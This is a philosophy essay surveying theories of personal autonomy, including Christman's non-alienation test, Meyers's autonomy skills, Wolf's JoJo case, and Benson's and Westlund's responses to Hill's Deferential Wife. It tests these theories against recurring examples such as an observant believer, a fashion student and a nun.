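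Condition 4 refers to her practical identity, meaning her sense of who she is and the standpoint from which she makes choices. Suppose she learns that her parents threw away letters from a cousin who had left the community. She is alienated if prayer now makes her feel duped and she wants no more to do with it, but not if she is furious with her parents and goes on praying. Regret about the parties she missed would not be enough, and she does not need to be able to leave the faith if she has no wish to repudiate it.

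Christman's examples of distorting factors for condition 5 are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits her chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. The believer passes, and her faith is her own, if her teachers tolerated awkward questions. She may fail if they taught her that doubt was a sin and punished it, even if she would serenely affirm her faith today.

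### Why alienation replaced identification

Christman replaced identification with non-alienation because identification can mean mere acknowledgement, which is too weak a requirement, or wholehearted approval, which is too strong. Alienation is stronger than a lack of enthusiasm. It involves feeling constricted by a trait, as though by an external force, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. Someone who puts family first but sometimes resents doing so is not alienated from that value. Christman thinks everyone has some inner conflict and that accepting it with irony may be healthy. The non-alienation test also suits people who have never formed an opinion about their norms, since it doesn't require them to have endorsed anything.

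Christman's 2009 wording of condition 4 requires both a negative judgement and a negative emotional reaction for alienation, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes alienation in his recent work as either one. Friedman's housewife is miserable at home but believes that she belongs there, so she has something like the feeling without the judgement. She is therefore alienated from her role under the encyclopedia's description but not under the 2009 wording.

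In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister doubts that any single attitude can settle whether a motive is autonomous. In one example, Sally knows that her fear of flying is irrational, but she treats it as a reason to drive. She sees the fear as an important part of who she is and thinks she would be untrue to herself if she ignored it. Killmister argues that a theory based on alienation would have to count at least some people like Sally as non-autonomous, and would miss that they act on what they take to be reasons.

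Daniel might feel this way about his guilt. He may find it absurd and still think of himself as a son who cannot eat on that day. Christman could answer that Daniel is not alienated from the guilt because it has a place in an acceptable story of his life. But that answer makes ownership too easy, because a norm Daniel thinks pointless would become his own as soon as he could fit it into such a story.

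### Deeply ingrained norms

Paul Benson objected to Christman's 1991 conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the fashion student has absorbed her norms of appearance so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had been aware of the process. She therefore passes the test, although Benson finds it implausible that she is autonomous in this respect.

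The 2009 conditions do not obviously change the result. The student often feels bad about her hair and her figure, but not about the idea that these measure her worth. If a friend explained how advertisers profit from her worries, she might agree and still keep her next salon appointment. Christman's examples of distortion don't seem to fit her either. Nobody has drugged or threatened her, and she does very well at college.

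Christman can reply that the norm is the student's own and that she would be better off without it. A critic cannot reject this reply by appealing only to how deep the norm goes. The observant believer's faith and most people's horror of cruelty may go just as deep, and the believer would have been no more likely to resist her faith. The critic could add that the student's norm is false or harms her, but would then be objecting to the norm's content, and so would have adopted a substantive theory.

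The twins are also a problem for Christman's test, although they were the best argument for looking at history. Weimer points out that a person's response to her history depends on the mind she has now. When Beth learns what the dean did, she responds with Ann's values, so she may be outraged at him but glad of the result, much as Christman's pianist is glad of his skill. In 1991 Christman himself had criticised a similar test by Robert Young, which counts a desire as autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman objected that severe enough conditioning could ensure that the person still identified with the desire.

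Christman now has condition 5 to exclude such cases, and he could classify Beth's reflection as distorted. But Beth reflects exactly as Ann does, so only their different pasts could explain why her reflection is distorted and Ann's is sound. Beth's history would then disqualify her values directly, and what she would think of that history would no longer matter.

### Distorted and hypothetical reflection

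A procedural theorist has to define distortion without first deciding which values are good. This is easy for drugs and torture, which would disturb a person's thinking on any subject. It is harder for education, because someone has to decide how much opportunity a child should have to ask questions. Christman describes distorting factors in general as ones that guarantee a particular result. This description mentions no values, but it covers too much. Parents who raise a daughter to find cruelty repellent come close to guaranteeing that she will never disown that feeling, yet hardly anyone would call her reflection distorted. If Christman made an exception because cruelty really is wrong, he would be relying on a judgement about values.

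Undistorted reflection also cannot simply mean accurate reflection. Christman reviews psychological research showing that people credit themselves with their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, find flaws in unflattering evidence and often mistake the causes of their own behaviour. He accepts that everyone's reflection is distorted to some extent and that condition 5 needs refining. He also gives an example in which an absorbed norm distorts reflection. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to his estranged wife. He reflects with the conscience of his Christian upbringing and mistakes his love for platonic concern. Longer reflection of that kind might alienate him from his love but not from the norm.

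A better definition of distorted reflection might count a person's reflection on a norm as distorted if she cannot do with it what she can do with her other values, such as follow an argument against it, imagine life without it or admit a doubt without panic. The fashion student may be able to criticize a political theory in a seminar but unable to consider a week without make-up. This definition does not exclude any norm because of its content. It assumes that being able to reconsider one's values is worth something, but so does any theory that relies on reflection. However, it would also apply to a mother who cannot calmly imagine abandoning her child, so it would need some account of which inabilities matter.

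The test also requires a fact about what the person would conclude. The believer might keep her faith if she heard its history from an affectionate aunt and lose it if she heard the same facts from an embittered former member. Christman reduces the effect of such accidents by requiring reflection in a variety of conditions, but he offers no rule for someone who would feel alienated in half of those conditions. Reflection can also alter the commitment being examined. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been thinking about the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake her partner and their bond. A year of scrutiny could weaken the believer's faith in the same way, and her alienation afterward would then be poor evidence about whether the faith was hers at the start.

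Quante sees a dilemma about the standard to use in the imagined reflection. If the standard comes from the person's own psychology, she may approve of a value that an observer thinks she should find alien. If it comes from general assumptions about human needs, her biography no longer matters, though it was the point of the theory. Christman chooses the person's own point of view and describes the test as purely subjective. That seems the better choice for a theory of which values are a person's own. The test gives a definite answer when her reactions would be stable, and when they would not be, it may be indeterminate whether the value is her own.

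A reviewer of the 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement. Someone could hold her values dogmatically all her life and still count as fully autonomous, as long as she would have approved of them if she had reflected. This objection has some force if Christman's account describes an ideal, but less if it describes basic autonomy, which has to include the many adults who seldom examine their lives. The reviewer also objects that other people could work out what she would think without consulting her, which is in tension with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves in politics.

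### Autonomous by default

Quante's main criticism is that "alienation" can be mild or deep. A person is mildly alienated from a trait if she does not wholeheartedly affirm it, and deeply alienated if she rejects it so vehemently that she can no longer function as a unified person. If mild alienation is enough to destroy autonomy, Christman's test is as demanding as the wholehearted identification he wanted to avoid. If only deep alienation destroys autonomy, the test is too lenient. For example, a man may steadily dislike the class snobbery he grew up with and wish he didn't feel it, yet have no difficulty keeping his job or sustaining his marriage. His snobbery would pass the test, although it hardly seems to be a value of his own.

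Quante thinks autonomy depends on the capacity for self-evaluation, which a person exercises whether he approves of a trait, rejects it or leaves the question open. Quante would therefore not use the man's verdict to settle the matter. On this view, deep alienation undermines autonomy because of its disabling effects, not because the verdict is negative. This is convincing about whether the man is an autonomous person, but it helps less with whether the snobbery is his own, since governing himself in condemning it does not make it one of his values.

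Quante draws a more radical proposal from this criticism, which is to stop looking for a complete list of conditions. People should count as autonomous by default, and anyone who doubts this in a particular case should have to give sufficient reasons. Nobody can list every possible challenge in advance, and Quante thinks that treating one another as autonomous ultimately rests on trust. Under this proposal, the observant believer doesn't have to prove that her faith is hers. Having learned it from her parents cannot be a sufficient reason for doubt, because everyone learned something from somebody, but having been locked in a cupboard whenever she asked a question might be. The default only settles who has to make the case, so it leaves open whether Benson has given a good enough reason to doubt that the fashion student's ideal of beauty is her own.

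## Competence tests, from autonomy skills to grasp of reasons

Frankfurt and Christman both judge whether a value is a person's own by her attitude to it, either the one she has now or the one she would form on reflection. The fashion student is a difficult case for both, because the upbringing that gave her the value may also have shaped her attitude to it. Diana Meyers looks instead at what a person is able to do, so the competence condition is central to her theory.

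In 1987 Meyers described autonomy as the difference between doing what one wants and doing what one really wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, the authentic self is a changing set of attributes that emerges as a person uses skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, rather than a complete self that reflection only has to uncover. A norm that Elena absorbed at five can therefore become part of her authentic self at thirty if she keeps it, perhaps in an altered form, while using those skills well.

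### The skills at work on one norm

In her chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Meyers sorts autonomy skills into seven groups: introspection, communication, memory, imagination, reasoning, self-nurturing and volition. Elena, whose parents taught her that family comes first, could use all of them to decide whether to take the job abroad or stay with her sick father.

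Elena notices through introspection that much of her dread of leaving is fear of what her aunts will say, though some of it is love for her father. She also has to judge how far to trust this reading of herself. She uses her communication skills to learn from a cousin who emigrated and from her father, who is less keen on her staying than she had assumed. She remembers that her mother gave up nursing school to look after a grandmother and never quite forgave anyone for it. (Meyers also counts memories of other people's stories, including those in novels.) With some imagination she sees that she has more than two options, since she could start the job a year late or share the care with her brother, whom nobody has thought to ask. When she reasons about these options, she realises that the family has only ever applied its rule to daughters.

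She then needs volitional skills to hold to her decision when the aunts start phoning, and self-nurturing skills to keep her balance and confidence if it turns out badly. She may stay, go, or keep a revised norm under which the whole family takes turns. On Meyers's account, which does not favour the job, whatever she decides is her own to the extent that she used the skills well.

For Meyers, neither feelings nor principles automatically take priority. Friedman's miserable housewife would have to interpret both her frustration and her belief that she belongs at home, and she might give up either one. She could still be conflicted afterward. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meyers rejects the ideal of wholeheartedness because a self is also divided, social, embodied and partly unconscious.

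Children pick up the skills mostly without noticing, from parents who use the skills in front of them, give them chances to practise and often prompt them to do so. Adults can then use the skills without a theory of them, much as they can walk around furniture without knowing physiology. Other people remain important throughout life. Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, starts from Meyers's account and develops a model of autonomy as dialogue. She offers it to defenders of care ethics, an approach to morality that begins with relationships like Elena's to her father.

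### What gender socialization does to the skills

An upbringing can strengthen some of these skills and weaken others. Meyers argues that Western cultures encourage women to be emotionally receptive and perceptive, which tends to help them discover what they feel but hinder them in defining and directing themselves. Men tend to get the opposite training. A woman might then know how unhappy a family rule makes her but be unable to picture living without it. Her brother might reorganise his life to pursue something he never much wanted.

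This is a broad generalisation about the sexes and must have many exceptions. More importantly, uneven training in autonomy skills can keep a norm in place even if nobody ever forbade the person to doubt it.

Meyers also distinguishes episodic autonomy, the ability to decide well in a particular situation, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide the major questions of a life, such as whether to have children or devote oneself to a career. She thinks oppressive socialization damages programmatic autonomy but need not damage episodic autonomy. Suppose a girl's family treats marriage as her only serious future. She may grow up to reason very well about whom to marry, where to live and how to run a household, but never see marriage itself as something to decide. Meyers would call her autonomous to a degree. Her friends, who see how capably she makes her other decisions, could easily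 assume she chose marriage in the same way.

### Women who comply with genital cutting

Meyers applies her account to a norm that many of her readers find abhorrent. In some communities custom requires the cutting of women's genitals, a practice that can lead to infection and death. Feminist research provides ample evidence, as Meyers (2000) argues in *Feminism and Women's Autonomy*, that many women exercise effective agency over the practice, some by going along with it and some by resisting. Some of those who comply have concluded that tradition, the cohesion of their group, or marriage and children matter more than bodily integrity. Meyers thinks we would need far more consensus than we have, or are likely to get, before we could say that such women never choose autonomously. (Her argument concerns women who choose. It does not apply to a small girl whose relatives arrange the cutting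 without asking her.)

Natalie Stoljar holds that no preference influenced by oppressive norms of femininity can be autonomous. Meyers replies in Veltman and Piper's volume that two women may do the same thing for different reasons, so the act alone does not show whether either is autonomous. She also objects that Stoljar's kind of theory makes a woman's autonomy depend on defying her community, and so leaves too much of the work of fighting injustice to vulnerable people. Feminists have also changed their minds before about which practices to oppose.

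Meyers leaves room for outsiders to act. She concedes that even a well-integrated and smoothly functioning person may need to examine herself rigorously and change drastically, and she favours education programmes that exercise autonomy skills. One programme invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and take their own experience seriously. Another invited them to empathise with women who had become infected, and with the grieving families of women and girls who had died. A third had them imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture, which presumably made it easier to ask whether the religion required the practice.

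The organisers were hardly neutral about what they presented to the women, since they chose the infections and the funerals and not, say, a family's pride. But a woman could do every exercise and still favour the custom. Susan Babbitt defends a more forceful method. She thinks that people may have to lose the preferences oppression gave them through a conversion they do not autonomously choose, and that this can make them more autonomous. Meyers points out that this works only if whoever brings about the conversion is right about its effects, since the same kind of experience could turn someone into a cult follower. The education programmes carry less of this risk because they also leave the woman better able to criticize the programme itself.

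Meyers expects that women with well-developed skills will, in general and over time, be less likely to submit to oppressive practices, though she doesn't claim this is guaranteed. This prediction about groups gives opponents of cutting a reason to support the programmes, but it can't settle whether a particular woman's compliance is her own.

### Objections to the skills account

Parents teach the skills as well as the norms, so the skills may seem to deserve no more trust. A partial reply is that people can use a skill against whoever taught it to them. A child who learns to ask for reasons at home may later ask for the reasons behind the fast. But teachers can also restrict where a skill gets used. The observant believer might have learned to argue from teachers who loved disputes about the meaning of scripture but changed the subject whenever a pupil asked why scripture had any authority.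 Her skill would be genuine, but underdeveloped on the subject that matters here. So it is no objection to Meyers that the believer's teachers taught her to argue, but it might be an objection that they taught her so narrowly.

Another objection concerns self-respect, which Meyers thinks people need to exercise these skills. Benson says this makes her theory weakly substantive, despite her claim that it places no limits on what people may autonomously value. Meyers replies that a theory can rely on values to describe how an autonomous person chooses without restricting what she can choose. Even rational choice theory, the usual model of neutrality, relies on consistency and knowledge of the relevant facts. Meyers compares these skills to the experimental method in science, which rests on values such as accurate data and repeatable results but doesn't determine what scientists will find.

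The comparison is fair for most norms, since Elena's self-respect does not determine whether she takes the job. It is less fair for a norm that targets the skills themselves. If a community teaches a woman that her own judgement is worthless and she fully believes it, she can hardly keep that belief while exercising the self-respect that Meyers requires. Meyers can say that her theory does not forbid the belief, but in practice the theory leaves little room for anyone to hold it autonomously.

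Skilled people can also leave a norm unexamined. Meyers gives the example of a woman who devotes all her insight, creativity and tenacity to raising perfect children or writing great novels, by other people's standards. If she never considers whether this life expresses her own desires, needs and values, she may be acting admirably but she isn't acting autonomously. To be autonomous, a person has to use her skills on questions about who she is and what matters to her, not just have them or use them constantly for other things.

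This requirement is more demanding than Christman's, since he requires only a general capacity to reflect. Uncomfortably, it casts doubt on whether the observant believer's religious norms are her own if she has used her skills only on her career and her politics. Meyers softens this result by saying that people should use the skills when they make significant decisions or sense trouble in their lives, and a contented believer may sense none. The fashion student, however, regularly feels bad about herself, which is a sign of trouble. If she has never tried to find out why, Meyers has a reason to doubt that the norm is hers, whatever its content.

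But suppose the student does investigate. She notices the bad feeling, talks it over with friends, imagines giving up the salon and concludes that she would feel better if she looked better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that false stereotypes may survive this process, since a person can use her skills competently while judging everything by the stereotype. JoJo might be even more competent than the student. He could be perceptive, inventive, sure of his own worth and very hard to push around, and still be a torturer. Susan Wolf and, in his early work, Paul Benson therefore proposed a different kind of competence, the ability to recognize reasons and act on them.

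### Wolf on JoJo's inability to see what is right

Wolf invented JoJo as a counterexample to what she calls the "deep self" view, which she finds in Frankfurt, Watson and Charles Taylor. On this view, people are responsible for an action if their will governs it and their deeper self governs their will. JoJo meets both conditions. As Faraci and Shoemaker explain, Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because he had no control over his upbringing and it is unclear whether anyone raised that way could have turned out differently.

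Giving JoJo one more layer of control would not help. When a person steps back from her parents' values and asks whether she really wants them, the self that asks is also a product of those parents, as Wolf remarks in a passage that Sider quotes in *Wolf on Freedom*. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) replaces the impossible requirement that responsible people have created themselves with the ordinary requirement that they be sane.

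Wolf models her account of sanity on the M'Naghten rule, a legal test of whether a defendant knew what he was doing and knew whether it was right or wrong. She defines sanity as the ability to recognize and appreciate both ordinary facts and moral ones. JoJo knows what happens in a torture chamber, but she thinks his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with it. She makes a weaker version of this claim about the slaveowners of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of her father's generation. Their societies strongly encouraged them to act badly, and she thinks this explains why we don't hold them fully responsible.

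Sider points out an asymmetry in this position. A girl's parents might shape her as thoroughly as Jo the First shaped his son, but make her kind. On Wolf's view, JoJo's upbringing deprived him of freedom and the girl's did not. The only difference is that the morality JoJo was taught was false. Wolf has a reason to accept this asymmetry, though the idea of "good brainwashing" sounds odd. In *Freedom Within Reason*, Wolf (1990) argues that some forces beyond our control are "friends to freedom" because they enable us to see the world for what it is. Learning to read is a fair comparison. A child does not choose it and later can't look at a word without reading it, but nobody thinks this makes her less free.

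Wolf can therefore answer Christman's difficulty about the parents who raise a daughter to find cruelty repellent. She can say that the daughter's horror does not make her any less free, because cruelty really is horrible.

Wolf's argument about JoJo himself requires that he be unable to see that torture is wrong, but the story shows only that he does not see it. When Faraci and Shoemaker presented the case to students, the students found this inability very hard to believe. They accepted it reluctantly, and only after their teachers added that JoJo's country had no contact with the outside world. An experiment on the same question also gave Wolf little support. JoJo does, after all, hear his prisoners scream. Wolf might reply that he has learned to take the sound as proof of his power, so that it never strikes him as a reason to stop. Whether he could come to hear it differently depends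 on his psychology, which can't be determined from a short description of his childhood.

### Benson's standards for a particular domain

Benson's early theory (1987, 1990) also requires what he calls normative competence, but does not tie it to objective morality. A person must be aware of the standards that apply in a domain, appreciate them, and use them competently when weighing what to do. These are the standards of the people and institutions she is connected to through friendship, family, work or neighbourhood. Benson thinks free actions reveal who we are, to ourselves and to others, in a context where criticism is possible. A new employee who can't tell which jokes her colleagues will find insulting does not fully control what her jokes reveal about her.

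JoJo fails Wolf's test if he cannot recognize that torture is wrong, however well he understands his own society. Whether he passes Benson's test depends on whose standards apply. He may be an expert in those of his father's court, where he knows which insults a ruler must punish and what the generals would consider weak. By those standards he is competent, and his cruelty shows everyone who he is. But governing also connects him with the people he governs, and he may be unable to see his actions as his prisoners do, in which case he would fail by their standards.

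Because Benson's test is relative in this way, he can call someone competent without first proving that one morality is correct, but he also has weaker grounds for criticising an oppressive community. The fashion student has mastered the fashion industry's standards, so Benson needs some other standard to call her incompetent. He saw this difficulty himself, and wrote that where the prevailing norms trivialise women, a woman who becomes competent in them is pursuing a self-destructive goal. He suggested that members of marginal groups develop alternative norms together, for example through consciousness-raising. This is sensible political advice, and it helps the student if some of her many friends live by other standards and she learns to apply those to herself. But it doesn't explain why their standards should count for more than the industry's, unless they are better standards, in which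 case Benson's view is close to Wolf's.

### Self-rule and being right

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith call being governed by good reasons "orthonomy", or right rule, and contrast it with autonomy. Critics suspect that tests like Wolf's require orthonomy under the name of autonomy, and so imply that foolish and wicked choices are never people's own.

Part of this criticism rests on a misreading. As Fischer and Ravizza (1992) explain in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, Wolf requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which someone can have and fail to use. A man who knows he ought to visit his mother but goes to the pub instead passes Wolf's test. Wolf also holds that reason often permits several courses of action, so more than one may be right. The observant believer and a sister who gave up the religion could both pass, provided each can appreciate the reasons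 for the other's way of life.

Christman has deeper objections to any requirement that people respond to objectively good reasons. He thinks that everyone would sometimes fail it, that it would reduce autonomy to clear thinking, and that it would lose the connection between autonomy and self-government. In *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, O'Shea replies that a demanding standard is acceptable for an ideal of character, which people can achieve to different degrees. He argues that responding to reasons involves feelings as well as thought, since concern or unease often alerts a person to a reason. He also argues that the capacity to recognize reasons is a central part of most people's selves, so they are not submitting to anyone else's will when they use it. O'Shea adds that Christman imposes standards of his own, because he rules out obviously inconsistent beliefs and desires even for a person who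 sees nothing wrong with inconsistency.

These replies are good ones for an ideal of character, but O'Shea grants that a demanding test could be a problem if it decided whom the state may overrule. Such a test is also a doubtful way to tell whether a value is someone's own. We can say that Beth's new values are not hers because the dean's brainwashers removed her old ones, and that Daniel's guilt is not his own value because he judges the fast pointless. JoJo has no earlier, kinder values and no private doubts, so it is hard to say which values would be his own if his cruelty is not.

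JoJo's inability to see what is wrong with torture may well be a reason to blame him less, and Wolf was writing about blame. Fischer and Ravizza note that in her book she uses "autonomy" to mean something else, a self that nothing outside it determines, and argues that we neither need this nor have much reason to want it. Other philosophers turned her test into a condition for governing oneself. Benson came to think that responsibility and autonomy should be kept separate, so in 1994 he revised his theory, adding the requirement that a person have a sense of her own worth.

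## Whether a deferential person can own her deference

Benson's new requirement concerned people who reason well but seem to let someone else run their lives. The standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who is proud to put her husband's wishes first.

Hill mainly wanted to know why servility seems to be a vice, as arrogance is, even when a servile person sacrifices only her own interests and nobody else seems to have a right to complain. Testing theories of autonomy was secondary. He suspected that people have duties to themselves, and Kant's remarks on respect for the moral law gave him an argument for a kind of self-respect that excludes servility. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) looks back on the essay and describes the failing as not appreciating one's equal basic rights as a human being. A person may not know she has these rights, or she may value them too little.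 The Deferential Wife agrees that women are men's equals, so her failing is probably the second.

If Hill is right, something is morally wrong with her deference. The deference could still be her own, since people's vices usually are their own.

### Three claims that conflict

The difficulty for theories of autonomy comes from three claims that cannot all be true.

1. The Deferential Wife wholeheartedly endorses her deference.
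2. If a person wholeheartedly endorses a motive, it is her own and she governs herself when she acts on it.
3. The Deferential Wife does not govern herself when she defers to her husband.

The second claim is a rough version of what procedural theories hold. (Christman would put non-alienation in place of endorsement, but she seems to pass that test too.)

Someone might reject the first claim because many real wives defer out of fear or lack of money. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, thinks that most women in unequal relationships are probably making the best of bad options. But their problem is external, like that of a woman who hands her purse to a mugger. To isolate the effect of an absorbed norm, we have to imagine a wife who could leave without ruin, whose husband doesn't threaten her, and who defers because she thinks it right. Garnett sees no reason to think that she must resent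 it deep down. People vary so much that deference can play any role in a person's psychology that other values can, and she may have learned it the way everyone learns their first values.

The third claim rests on an intuition, which Garnett explains by defining deference more exactly. When her husband wants something, the wife treats that as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. If he had wanted different guests, she would have had an equally weighty reason to invite them. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason, because she would hand over her ring or stand on one leg if he demanded that instead. The wife gives her husband's wishes this power without any threat.

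Following expert advice differs from deference because it means relying on the expert's judgement, not on what the expert wants. Suppose a patient learns from an email left open that her doctor has a grudge against her and has prescribed a drug that will harm her. If she still trusts the doctor's expertise, she will take the drug the doctor privately thinks best. Love also differs from deference. A loving daughter may refuse to let her elderly father move in if a care home would serve him better, whereas an obedient one takes him in because he wants it.

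A second case will help compare the answers to this puzzle. Agnes grew up in a devout Catholic family and became a nun at thirty, with a vow of obedience. On her superior's orders, she has since moved to another city and taught a subject she dislikes. She says that self-will is the main thing that comes between people and God, and that a community can't work if everyone chooses her own tasks. Her brother thinks she is wasting a good mind. She has heard him out many times and can tell him which of his points trouble her.

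### Benson on feeling fit to answer

Benson rejects the second claim, because he thinks a person can endorse her motives and still lack something that self-government requires. His 1994 argument uses a case of gaslighting, or leading someone to distrust her own mind without good cause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, an excitable, imaginative and passionate woman sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician she trusts, decides she is unstable and "hysterical", and treats her as if she were mad. She becomes helpless and disoriented.

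Her reasoning is intact, since she believes a doctor she has reason to trust, and he relies on a science that her society respects. She therefore does not resist the change in how she sees herself, so Christman's 1991 conditions would not obviously exclude it. Benson argues that she has lost her sense of being worthy to act, which he defines as regarding oneself as competent to answer for one's conduct in light of the demands one thinks others might appropriately make. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, similarly argues that gaslighting distorts the practice of giving reasons, so that the victim acquiesces rationally and loses self-respect.

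Other philosophers think the missing condition is self-trust. Trudy Govier observed that victims of rape and incest tended to blame themselves and lose confidence in their competence and judgement. She argues that a person can govern herself by critical reflection only if she can rely on it. Carolyn McLeod describes Anna, who is in turmoil after miscarrying at six weeks. People in her position are told that the miscarriage was "a blessing in disguise". Because others do not treat her grief as warranted, Anna comes to doubt her competence even to say what she feels.

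The gaslit woman clearly fails Benson's test, but the Deferential Wife may pass. Her pride in her role does not settle the matter, because the test is whether she feels competent to answer for her choices. Suppose a neighbour asks why she gave up her friends for a third move. She fails if she feels that it is not her place to have a view on such things, but passes if she feels fully competent to explain that a wife belongs with her husband, however low she ranks her own interests. The fashion student may also pass, since she may feel quite able to answer for herself by the standards of the fashion industry. Benson's condition therefore explains one way of losing autonomy, but not why a confident, proud wife would lack it.

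Agnes easily passes the test because she expects to answer to God for her obedience, even if she calls herself a wretched sinner in her prayers. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, points out that his condition leaves plenty of room for non-liberal ideas of self-worth.

A person can feel competent without being competent. A man whom nobody has ever dared to contradict, for example, may be sure that he can answer for everything he does. McLeod's condition excludes people who overestimate themselves, because it requires self-trust to be justified. This is good advice about when to rely on one's own judgement, but it is less convincing as a test of ownership, because the man's values don't seem any less his own when he overrates his ability to defend them.

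Catriona Mackenzie adds that a person can sustain the sense that she may speak for herself only in relationships where others recognize that she may. This seems too strong. Enslaved people planned escapes and revolts in societies whose laws treated them as property, and many evidently thought themselves fit to decide. Mackenzie could reply that they had recognition from one another, or from parents they remembered. That is plausible, but it makes recognition a cause of self-worth, and someone who had self-worth without recognition would still meet Benson's condition, which concerns only how she regards herself.

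Benson openly values self-worth and describes his theory as weakly substantive, but a proceduralist may doubt that he needs self-worth as a separate condition. In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, Allen defends a content-neutral theory against the gaslighting case by explaining how self-esteem promotes free agency. One could say, for example, that the woman's self-doubt stops her from using her capacity to reflect, which any procedural theory already requires. This explanation fits Govier's victims well but Benson's woman less well, because she does reflect and concludes that she is unfit.

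### Westlund on answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund also rejects the second claim, but she looks at what happens when someone questions the wife. On her view, a person governs herself only if she is disposed to hold herself answerable to critical perspectives other than her own for the commitments that guide her actions. She need not have examined every commitment, which would be too much to ask, but it is not enough that her commitments would survive an ideal examination she never begins.

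Westlund developed this view partly in response to Bratman, who thinks that a person's settled policies speak for her because they organize her life over time. Suppose a woman depressed about her weight adopts an exercise policy and plans her weeks around it. Westlund thinks we would naturally say that the depression is speaking, not the woman. A deeply deferential person likewise has a policy of deferring, and her only grounds for it are also deferential. If asked why she follows her husband, she gives his reasons, and if asked why his reasons should decide the matter, she gives his reasons for that too. She takes every challenge to be addressed to him through her.

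This test can separate people who behave identically. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One will consider what critics say and respond to it, even if they never convince her, and the other will not. By this test, only the first is autonomous. Hill doesn't describe the Deferential Wife fully enough to show which woman she resembles. Agnes resembles the first. She teaches chemistry because her superior told her to, but she can also explain why she obeys, and she takes her brother's criticism of that explanation as addressed to her.

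Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, adopts Westlund's condition and holds that people fail it if their justifications always fall back on someone else's conclusions, religious dogma or social pressure. This would be too harsh if it meant that Agnes's justifications may not end with scripture. Everyone's justifications end somewhere, and her brother's may end with a bare conviction that people should make their own choices. A more reasonable test is whether Agnes can recognize an objection to her starting point as something she has to think about.

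Several philosophers criticized the theory in a 2011 symposium, and Westlund replied to them. James Rocha thinks the test is too easy to pass. It would count a woman under the Taliban as autonomous if she fervently believed in its sexist values and could defend them against anyone who challenged her. He also mentions Clayton Bigsby, a character from a Dave Chappelle sketch. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who doesn't know he is black and can write scores of books defending his views. Rocha supposes that Bigsby would keep these views after learning the truth because he holds them so deeply. It seems strange to say that someone controls his own life when his values imply that he is worth less than other people.

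Westlund answers that Bigsby fails her test because he is too sure of his arguments to consider that he might be wrong. Answerability requires some humility, by which she means openness to finding that one can't defend a commitment. Overconfidence can therefore undermine autonomy as much as self-doubt can. This requirement explains why people like Bigsby fail without appealing to the content of their values, but it makes the test harder for the devout. Agnes passes because her brother's arguments can trouble her. Another nun, just as articulate, might fail because she treats every doubt as a temptation. Many people who oppose torture and would not seriously consider that they could be mistaken might fail too.

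A test of dialogue is also less unfair to quiet people than it may seem, even to a shy farmer who hates explaining himself or a monk whose order keeps silence. Westlund doesn't require anyone to justify everything to everybody on demand, and the critic may be imaginary. The farmer can pass if he lies awake thinking about his daughter's remark and later changes his mind without telling anyone why.

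Benson objects that Westlund needs standards for which challenges are legitimate, and that people disagree about those standards. Westlund accepts this, but says the standards are open to debate like everything else. A person may even deny that she ever owes anyone a reply, provided she holds herself answerable for that denial. Westlund compares this with the theory that autonomy consists in reflective endorsement, under which a person can be autonomous without endorsing the theory itself. The comparison is fair, because although Westlund's view demands a particular relation to oneself, people who have that relation can disagree about almost everything, including its value.

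Westlund doubts that answerability depends on a prior belief in one's own worth, because human psychology is too complicated for that. A proud wife who puts her own interests second lacks self-worth in one sense, but has it in another because she takes pride in playing her part well. Westlund treats holding oneself answerable as itself a form of self-respect, which may exist alongside a low opinion of oneself.

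Stoljar raises the problem of people whom nobody ever challenges. A girl without schooling, in a village where everyone agrees, may never be asked to answer for her values. She may never develop the disposition to do so, in which case Westlund's supposedly modest condition is very demanding. Westlund thinks that most cultures are complicated enough to give a critic some basis for a challenge. Where there is none, she accepts that a person's autonomy depends on whether she would have answered a critic. After all, most people hold some values that nobody has ever questioned. This is a reasonable answer about people who have the disposition. But Westlund has to conclude that people whose upbringing never let it develop are not autonomous, and Stoljar's point is that there may be a great many of them.

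Christman raises the most important objection about ownership. He argues that a person who begins to answer her critics may well return to the values she started with, and that those values were hers all along, even though she had lacked a competence. Stoljar makes a related point about the two fundamentalist women. Both regard their religion as essential to who they are, so it is hard to believe that only one of them is authentically committed to it.

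Westlund largely conceded this. She said the discussion had convinced her that authenticity is more naturally a matter of a person's integrated identity than of self-government, so a person can have one without the other. But she denied that answerability is only skill in sorting through reasons. A deeply deferential woman may be quite capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, yet not expect herself to do so. Given her concession, Westlund's theory shows that a norm can be part of who someone is while she still fails to govern herself in following it, but no longer that the wife's deference is not her own.

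### Friedman's threshold

Friedman keeps the second claim and gives up the third. In her 2003 theory, a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants that she has endorsed on reflection and that express what she cares about most deeply. This reflection need not be conscious or highly deliberate, and it can include feelings. If the Deferential Wife really cares about serving her husband, her deference is autonomous.

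Friedman applies this even to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Coercion makes people's reflections less likely to show what they really care about, but Friedman thinks they can still find out and act on it. The woman may even see that staying will reduce her future autonomy and decide that other things matter more to her.

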